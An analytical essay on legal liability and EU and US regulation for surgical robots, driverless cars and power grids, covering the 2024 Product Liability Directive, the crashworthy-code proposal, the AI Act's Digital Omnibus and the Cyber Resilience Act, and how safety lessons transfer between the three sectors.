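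The remote assistant who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals may be a better example of the danger. If a child had been hurt, investigators could easily have found the assistant's wrong answer in the records. They would have needed longer to establish why a car that had already stopped safely sent a request for permission to go to a person in another state. The British Act's immunity protects people in the driver's seat from this kind of blame, but a company that employs remote assistants could still try to blame those assistants.

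### Harm through a hacker

If an intruder disables a car's brakes and someone dies, the intruder is liable but may be in another country or impossible to identify. The victim's family will seek compensation from the carmaker, which will reply that a criminal caused the crash.

American courts often treat someone else's crime as a superseding cause, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A landlord who leaves a lock broken after several burglaries can't escape liability by blaming the next burglar, because the lock is there to keep burglars out. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that leaves out message authentication shouldn't be able to escape liability by blaming a hacker. A victim's family would have a stronger case if the attack was foreseeable, which became much easier to prove for cars after researchers remotely hacked a Jeep in 2015.

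It is harder to show how much protection was reasonable, because Hand's inequality requires a value for P, the probability of harm, and nobody has a good estimate of it for attacks. If authentication cost $10 per car, adding it to the 1.4 million vehicles in the Jeep recall would cost $14 million. At $5 million per death, the precaution would be worthwhile if it prevented at least three deaths, but a jury would have to guess whether it would have done so.

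US courts have rarely had to answer such questions. Some owners sued, saying they had overpaid for hackable cars, but federal appeals courts rejected their claims in 2017 and 2022 because nobody had hacked the cars and the owners couldn't show a concrete loss.

### The new European rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and someone else's act together cause the harm. The explanatory recitals in the EU's pre-publication text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), give the example of an outsider who exploits a security vulnerability. The victim still has to show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so a successful attack doesn't prove a defect. A car that any stranger can stop over the mobile network would probably fail this test, while one that resisted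 everyone except a government's specialists might pass.

The same rule would change a case like *Benavides*. In Florida, Tesla was responsible for only a third of the compensation, but under the directive a maker would owe an injured bystander all of it and could then try to recover part from the driver. Warnings would also help the maker less because, according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes predictable lapses of concentration.

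The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive covers software in any form, including programs that run on a remote server, but not mere information. It exempts open-source software shared non-commercially, although a company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in the software. A company that develops driverless cars for its own taxi service also counts as a manufacturer.

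A maker could once escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software under its control, a faulty update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, so a maker might be tempted to sell a product it can't update. However, other European laws require security support for many products. If owners negligently fail to install an update and are hurt as a result, a court can reduce their compensation.

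Digital services that a product needs to function count as components. The server that sends commands to rooftop inverters would probably qualify, so its failure could make the inverters defective. Internet access doesn't count, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine because it can't reach a remote assistant might test this rule.

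Victims also get help with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose what it knows, in an understandable form if necessary, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a rule on cybersecurity or on keeping logs. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, as it may with machine learning, the victim has to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

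Suppose an intruder replays old commands to a surgical robot and injures a patient. The patient could ask for the robot's logs and the part of its safety case that deals with forged messages. If the engineers had listed this attack as a possible defeater and done nothing about it, the safety case would be strong evidence against the company. A lawyer might advise engineers to write down fewer doubts, which would make safety cases worse. But a company without a record of its reasoning would find it harder to rebut a presumption of defect.

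Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The right to compensation normally ends 10 years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Ordinary updates don't restart this period. Industrial controllers often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, so some will outlast the maker's liability.

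### How far countries have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write from the defendants' side, found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress.

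Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

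A delay matters to victims because they generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. Courts can interpret existing law in light of the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows. Someone who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the state, but this is a slow way to get money for medical treatment.

National laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland won't let makers use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, so victims there might have to show only that proof is difficult, rather than excessively difficult. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this omission and expect claimants to sue in the countries with the most favourable rules.

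### Crashworthy code

The directive lets courts compensate victims without deciding how carefully developers wrote the software. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, proposed a different approach in *Crashworthy Code* (2019), an article about cyber-physical systems. He assumes that complex software will always contain errors. Holding developers liable for every failure will discourage useful machines without making the code much better, but never holding them liable leaves victims to bear the losses from risks they can't control.

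Choi models his approach on a change in the law on car crashes. In 1968, a federal appeals court rejected carmakers' argument that they had no duty to protect people in collisions that the car hadn't caused. The case involved a Chevrolet Corvair whose steering column had struck the driver's head in a head-on collision. The court reasoned that carmakers know crashes will happen, so they must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. They are liable for the additional harm that a safer design would have prevented, but not for the crash itself.

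Choi would ask the same of software. Developers would have to build in ways to contain the consequences of errors, such as independent checks and safe fallbacks, but wouldn't have to prevent every error. A court could then judge whether these protections were adequate without evaluating millions of lines of code. By this standard, the makers of the Therac-25 would be liable for removing the interlocks, regardless of the quality of their programming. Uber would have to explain why it switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the Tempe crash.

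The Cruise accident shows the idea's appeal and a problem with it. A human driver caused the first collision, and the taxi then made the injuries worse by dragging the pedestrian. To use invented figures, if the injuries would have cost $3 million without the dragging and cost $8 million with it, Cruise would owe the $5 million difference. But the taxi dragged the pedestrian because it was carrying out its fallback, which was to move out of traffic. Having a fallback can't be enough, so the court would still have to judge the perception software that selected it.

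Another objection is that software has no equivalent of a crash test. Carmakers can test safety by crashing a car into a wall with a dummy inside and measuring the forces, because most collisions are similar. Software can fail in far more ways, and engineers can't easily prove that a backup is independent of the system it protects. Attackers may also exploit the backup, as researchers did when they repeatedly triggered a surgical robot's emergency stop. And if an image classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, the backup may never start, because the output looks normal.

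Choi's standard could also leave some victims with nothing. If a driverless car with excellent safeguards kills someone because of an error they couldn't contain, the developer has met the standard, but under strict liability the family could still receive compensation. Crashworthiness therefore seems better as an additional duty than as a replacement for product liability. It would be most useful where the missing safeguard is simple, such as a physical interlock or a speed limit built into a motor drive, because a court can establish whether the machine had one and what it would have prevented.

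## Which lessons carry over between surgery, driving and the grid

Choi proposed applying a rule about car crashes to every machine that software controls. Extending a rule this way works only if the machines are alike in the ways that matter. Treating surgical robots, driverless cars and power grids as one class of system, and judging their safety and security together, requires the same assumption on a larger scale.

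### The argument for a shared framing

1. Surgical robots, driverless cars and power grids all run on control loops.
2. In all of them, the same four kinds of unsafe control action create hazards.
3. In all of them, an outsider can cause those actions through a network.
4. Similar problems call for similar solutions.
5. Engineers should therefore use common methods, and governments should set common rules.

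The claim about control loops is true and can be made fairly precise. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers: sensors and motors, the operating system and internal communications, the software that perceives and decides, and the remote servers that supply updates and data. They fit a driverless car into the same layers. A power grid also fits, with instruments and breakers at the bottom and the manufacturers' servers at the top. However, the layers also describe an internet-connected washing machine, which nobody would regulate like a surgical robot.

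The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to every machine, because a command can only be missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong length. This makes them a good checklist, but it also means we can't conclude that cars and power grids are alike just because the checklist fits both.

The systems differ more in how exposed they are through networks. Waymo's cars depend on a radio link, and grid operators switch equipment hundreds of kilometres away, but Stryker's surgical arm has no network connection.

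Surgery, driving and the grid can share safety methods without needing the same rules. Engineers can ask how late a command may safely arrive in any of these systems, but the answer depends on the machine. A rule that every command must arrive within 3 milliseconds would suit a substation breaker but be far too strict for a surgeon's console.

### The case against

A general safety method can prompt people to ask when an action is unsafe, but it takes a specialist to answer, and safety depends mostly on the answer. To save the Spanish grid, engineers would have needed to know that each disconnection would push the voltage higher, not just that a disconnection can be unsafe. Similarly, someone has to know which duct a surgeon must not cut, or how much a wet road lengthens braking distance.

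A literature review of industry and healthcare gives some support to each side. Lindhout and Reniers (2025), in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors*, list 42 standards that apply to the safety and security of cyber-physical systems, including IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304. The large number of standards suggests that the machines differ. But the review also reports that some standards overlap or conflict, and that care robots, which may serve food or hand out medicine, have no clear classification. Products like these, which belong to no sector, can end up without suitable rules.

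Lindhout and Reniers also found that safety and security management have become entangled. This supports judging safety and security together, but it doesn't show that lessons carry over from one field to another, such as from surgery to carmaking.

### A test for borrowing

A lesson from surgery, driving or the grid carries over to another of the three if the feature that made it work is present there too. Checking for that feature is more useful than asking whether the three systems are alike.

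The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie made a similar argument about social policy in 2012. A project in Tamil Nadu, India, had improved children's nutrition, partly by teaching mothers about food. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved little. One explanation is that in many households there, fathers did the shopping and grandmothers shared out the food, so the mothers taught by the project didn't decide what their children ate.

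The test is easy to abuse, because someone who likes a lesson can describe its key feature so vaguely that every machine has it. It helps to find a case where the lesson failed because the feature was missing. It also helps to have the differences between the domains written down beforehand:

| | Surgical robot | Driverless car | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Fractions of a second while an instrument moves, often minutes once it stops | A second or two in an emergency | Milliseconds for a short circuit, seconds for falling frequency, minutes for an overheating line |
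| Safe state | Frozen for a short time, then surgery by hand | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | None for the whole grid, though parts of it can disconnect |
| Who is exposed, and did they consent? | One patient, who agreed to the operation | Passengers, who chose the ride, and other road users, who didn't | Everyone connected, and nobody asked them |
| Operator's training | About ten years in medicine, plus some practice on the robot | None for passengers; company training for remote assistants | Professional training, with a certification exam in North America |
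| Identical units that can fail together | More than 10,000 da Vinci robots | Thousands of robotaxis, or over a million ordinary cars | Few large power stations are alike, but one company may control hundreds of thousands of inverters |
| Who must approve it | The FDA in the US, usually an independent testing body in the EU | No federal agency in the US, though some states require permits; a national authority in the EU | Nobody approves the whole grid, but its owners must follow technical rules |

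A software fault shared by Intuitive's surgical robots could interrupt about 1,000 operations at once. That is how many would be under way on average if each of the roughly 10,000 daily operations on its systems lasts two and a half hours. Each of those patients has a surgical team in the room, so the number of people able to help grows with the number of robots in use. Hundreds of stalled robotaxis, by contrast, have to share a limited number of remote assistants.

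Consent also affects how much risk is acceptable. A patient accepts the risks of surgery in exchange for a benefit, after talking with a doctor. Pedestrians are exposed to the risks of driverless cars without having agreed to them and without getting a ride.

### Hardware limits and untrusted networks

The Therac-25 showed the need for hardware limits that work independently of the software. An interlock on the earlier machine worked because the strong beam was always dangerous without its target, and a simple device could detect that state. The lesson carries over well to surgical robots when a dangerous state is as easy to detect. For example, an instrument inside a patient hardly ever needs to move at 200 mm/s, so a speed limit can be built into the motor drives. However, no simple device can detect that an instrument is at the wrong bile duct.

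Hardware limits carry over only partly to driving and the grid. BMW can cap the steering force of a lane-keeping assistant because staying in lane never requires a sharp turn. A driverless car may have to swerve around a child, so its cap must be looser and gives less protection. On the grid, relays already protect individual machines this way, but they can't protect the whole network because disconnecting a power station helps in some situations and does harm in others.

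Attackers reached Poland's smaller heating plant from a wind farm through a private network, which is a good reason to treat every connected network as untrusted. Under this approach, which security engineers call "zero trust", a device checks each command even if it comes from inside the company. The route a message takes doesn't prove who sent it on any network, so the lesson carries over to surgery, driving and the grid. It also applies to a robot that receives its surgical plans on a USB drive, since the plans still come from another computer.

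The method of checking has to differ between systems. A substation relay must finish its work, including the check, within 3 ms. A relay too old to do any checking needs a newer device in front of it to do it instead. Doctors need a way to bypass the check on an implant in an emergency.

### Stopping when in doubt

Factory machines and trains often stop when a sensor gives a strange reading. Suppose that stopping causes an expected harm of s per minute, that it takes T minutes to resolve the doubt, and that carrying on would cause an expected harm of c. Stopping is the better choice if

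s × T < c

Suppose a car is unsure about a dark traffic light. In arbitrary units, let the harm from stopping be s = 2 per minute and the expected harm from driving on be c = 10. If a remote assistant answers in half a minute, stopping does 1 unit of harm and is clearly the better choice. If hundreds of cars request help at once and the answer takes seven and a half minutes, stopping does 15 units of harm and is the worse choice. The car is equally unsure in both cases, but the waiting time T depends on how many other cars have stopped.

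In surgery, stopping may do almost no harm at first, but the harm rises quickly if the patient is bleeding, so the robot should freeze only briefly. Stopping the grid does serious harm from the first second because hospitals, traffic lights and home ventilators lose power. The rule "stop when in doubt" therefore works for driving in ordinary conditions and for surgery as a brief pause, but not for the grid as a whole.

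### Fixing a whole fleet at once

Waymo installed an update meant to fix its school-bus problem on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. It could do this quickly because the cars are alike, one company controls them, and each can be parked for a few minutes without hurting anyone. Surgical robots of the same model meet these conditions between operations, so they can also be updated quickly if the hospital chooses the time. Most grid equipment can't, because it was made by many companies over several decades and updating it may require switching off a line.

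Rooftop inverters look like an exception, because one manufacturer can update a million of them. Updating them at night avoids losing solar power during the restart, but a hidden fault could still switch them all off at noon. If grid operators want to lose no more than 100 MW to a bad update, the manufacturer can begin with 20,000 inverters of 5 kW and wait for a sunny day before continuing. Updating a million inverters this way would take 50 batches, so a known security flaw would stay open for a long time. The manufacturer could enlarge the batches as its confidence grows, but grid operators should have a say in how fast, since they have to replace any lost power.

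### Professionals and the duty to limit harm

The learned-intermediary rule, under which a device maker warns the doctor instead of the patient, depends on a surgeon who has time to think before the operation and can refuse to use the robot. The rule does not carry over to driving, where nobody has this role. A remote assistant has only a few seconds to consider a single question, and a pedestrian has no adviser.

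It works somewhat better on the grid. Control-room staff are trained and can plan a safe arrangement of the network hours ahead, but in Spain the final 38 seconds left too little time for manual action. They also serve millions of people at once and may cut off some to protect the rest, while a surgeon may not sacrifice one patient for others. A power company's engineers are most like surgeons when they buy equipment, because they can test a relay and reject it, which a family buying a solar inverter can't do.

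The duty to limit harm after a failure comes from the law on crashworthy cars. It works because a designer can reduce injuries without knowing what will cause the collision. Surgical robots and power grids also fail in unforeseen ways, so the duty carries over to both. A hospital can keep a team ready to finish an operation by hand, and a grid operator can keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity.

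Specific safeguards carry over less easily. Even within Spain's grid, automatic load shedding didn't help against excessive voltage. Enforcement also differs. American courts can hold a carmaker to this duty, but they largely protect power companies from claims over outages, so a regulator would have to enforce it on the grid.

### Three routes into the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general law, with its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI. Makers of such systems have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow human oversight and protect against attack. Surgical robots, cars and grids nevertheless come under it in different ways:

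| | Surgical robot | Driverless car | Grid safety component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B | Annex III |
| What applies | The Act's high-risk duties, alongside medical device law | Vehicle law, into which the Commission may write similar requirements | The Act's high-risk duties directly |
| Starting date | 2 August 2028 | Whenever the vehicle rules change | 2 December 2027 |
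| Who checks | Usually an independent testing body | A national vehicle authority | The maker itself |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties by 16 months for grid components and by a year for medical devices, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The AI Act has little direct effect on cars. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, which includes cars. The European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

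The grid route covers only safety components. The amended definition includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property, but excludes software that is used only to improve performance and has no bearing on safety. A program that finds the cheapest mix of power stations seems to be exempt, unless a wrong answer could overload the network. The Act's original recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so an intrusion detector on a substation network wouldn't count, even though it may keep an attacker away from the breakers.

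### What the Omnibus changed for machinery and medical devices

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Factory robots and surgical robots now follow different regulatory routes, even if they use the same motors and vision model.

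Medical devices stayed in Section A. The European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into device law, but the member states preferred two parallel sets of duties and prevailed, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. As a partial concession, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection.

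This may change, because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B as well. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted further rules applying them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. By early December 2026, the Parliament's health committee had adopted a position that keeps most of the proposal with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

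The European Union also lets a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the starting date keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years, and its maker would have a reason to avoid improving it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

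### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Article 2, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), excludes medical devices and vehicles under the EU's approval rules. It has no general exclusion for grid equipment, so new relays, inverters and smart meters will normally have to comply.

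The reasoning behind the Act's exclusions resembles the transfer test. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that medical device law already requires IT security throughout a product's life, and that vehicle approval includes the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates. The Act does apply when vehicle makers sell the same systems separately, outside that approval. The European Commission later excluded motorcycles and similar vehicles too, because UN Regulation 155 will give them comparable protection.

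Makers of surgical robots and grid equipment have different legal duties, even though the protection is comparable. The Cyber Resilience Act gives the maker of an inverter 24 hours to report an exploited flaw, but medical device law has no matching deadline for a surgical robot. The Omnibus added another difference by treating an AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements as also meeting those of the AI Act. A maker of grid equipment can use this shortcut, but a maker of surgical robots can't, because its product is outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

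The main weakness for the grid is the age of its equipment. Products sold before the rules take effect are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A controller bought in 2027 with a 15-year working life will still be in use in 2042.

### The American approach

The United States has no federal counterpart to either European law. The FDA reviews surgical robots before sale, whereas carmakers certify their own cars. NERC drafts reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, the industry votes on them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves or rejects them. The commission can also order NERC to address a particular subject. The states handle most regulation of rooftop inverters.

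Each agency knows its own machines, so its rules can cover details that a general law would leave out, such as the latency of a surgical robot. But lessons from one sector don't automatically reach the others. For example, federal regulators review the security of connected surgical robots before sale, but not that of robotaxis. And while the NTSB publishes detailed reports on selected car crashes, no federal body does the same for injuries from surgical robots, so other industries have less to learn from surgery.

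### General rules or sector rules

General rules can address risks that recur wherever engineers use AI. The European Union names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and argues that the AI Act adds to product law on these points without repeating it. General rules also cover products that fall outside any sector's rules, such as care robots. A company that sells the same vision model to carmakers and hospitals would have one set of requirements to learn.

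The device industry says the duplication is real. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale, so a second assessment of the AI part would add paperwork without protecting patients. The association's members would save money under sector rules, but the example is fair. A general definition can also fit a sector badly. The AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A day-long national blackout caused by an AI fault would be reversible, so it would count only because of the deaths or damage it caused.

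Opponents of the move to Section B worry more about what happens to the duties during the transition. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign group's paper, warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, whose members earn money from testing, gave a similar warning. Their objection is strong if the law leaves the timing of the new sector rules open, but setting a deadline and listing what the rules must contain would weaken it.

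The six lessons suggest splitting the rules between a general law and sector regulators. A general law can require every maker to verify commands and plan for failure, because the reasons for both apply in surgery, driving and the grid. When to stop, how fast to update and how far to rely on a trained person depend on the machine, so a regulator who knows the machine should make those decisions. The EU's arrangement for machinery comes closest to this, since the general law sets the minimum and the sector law has to work out the details. It depends on the Commission finishing those details by August 2028, and the AI Act's own deadlines had to move because technical standards were late.
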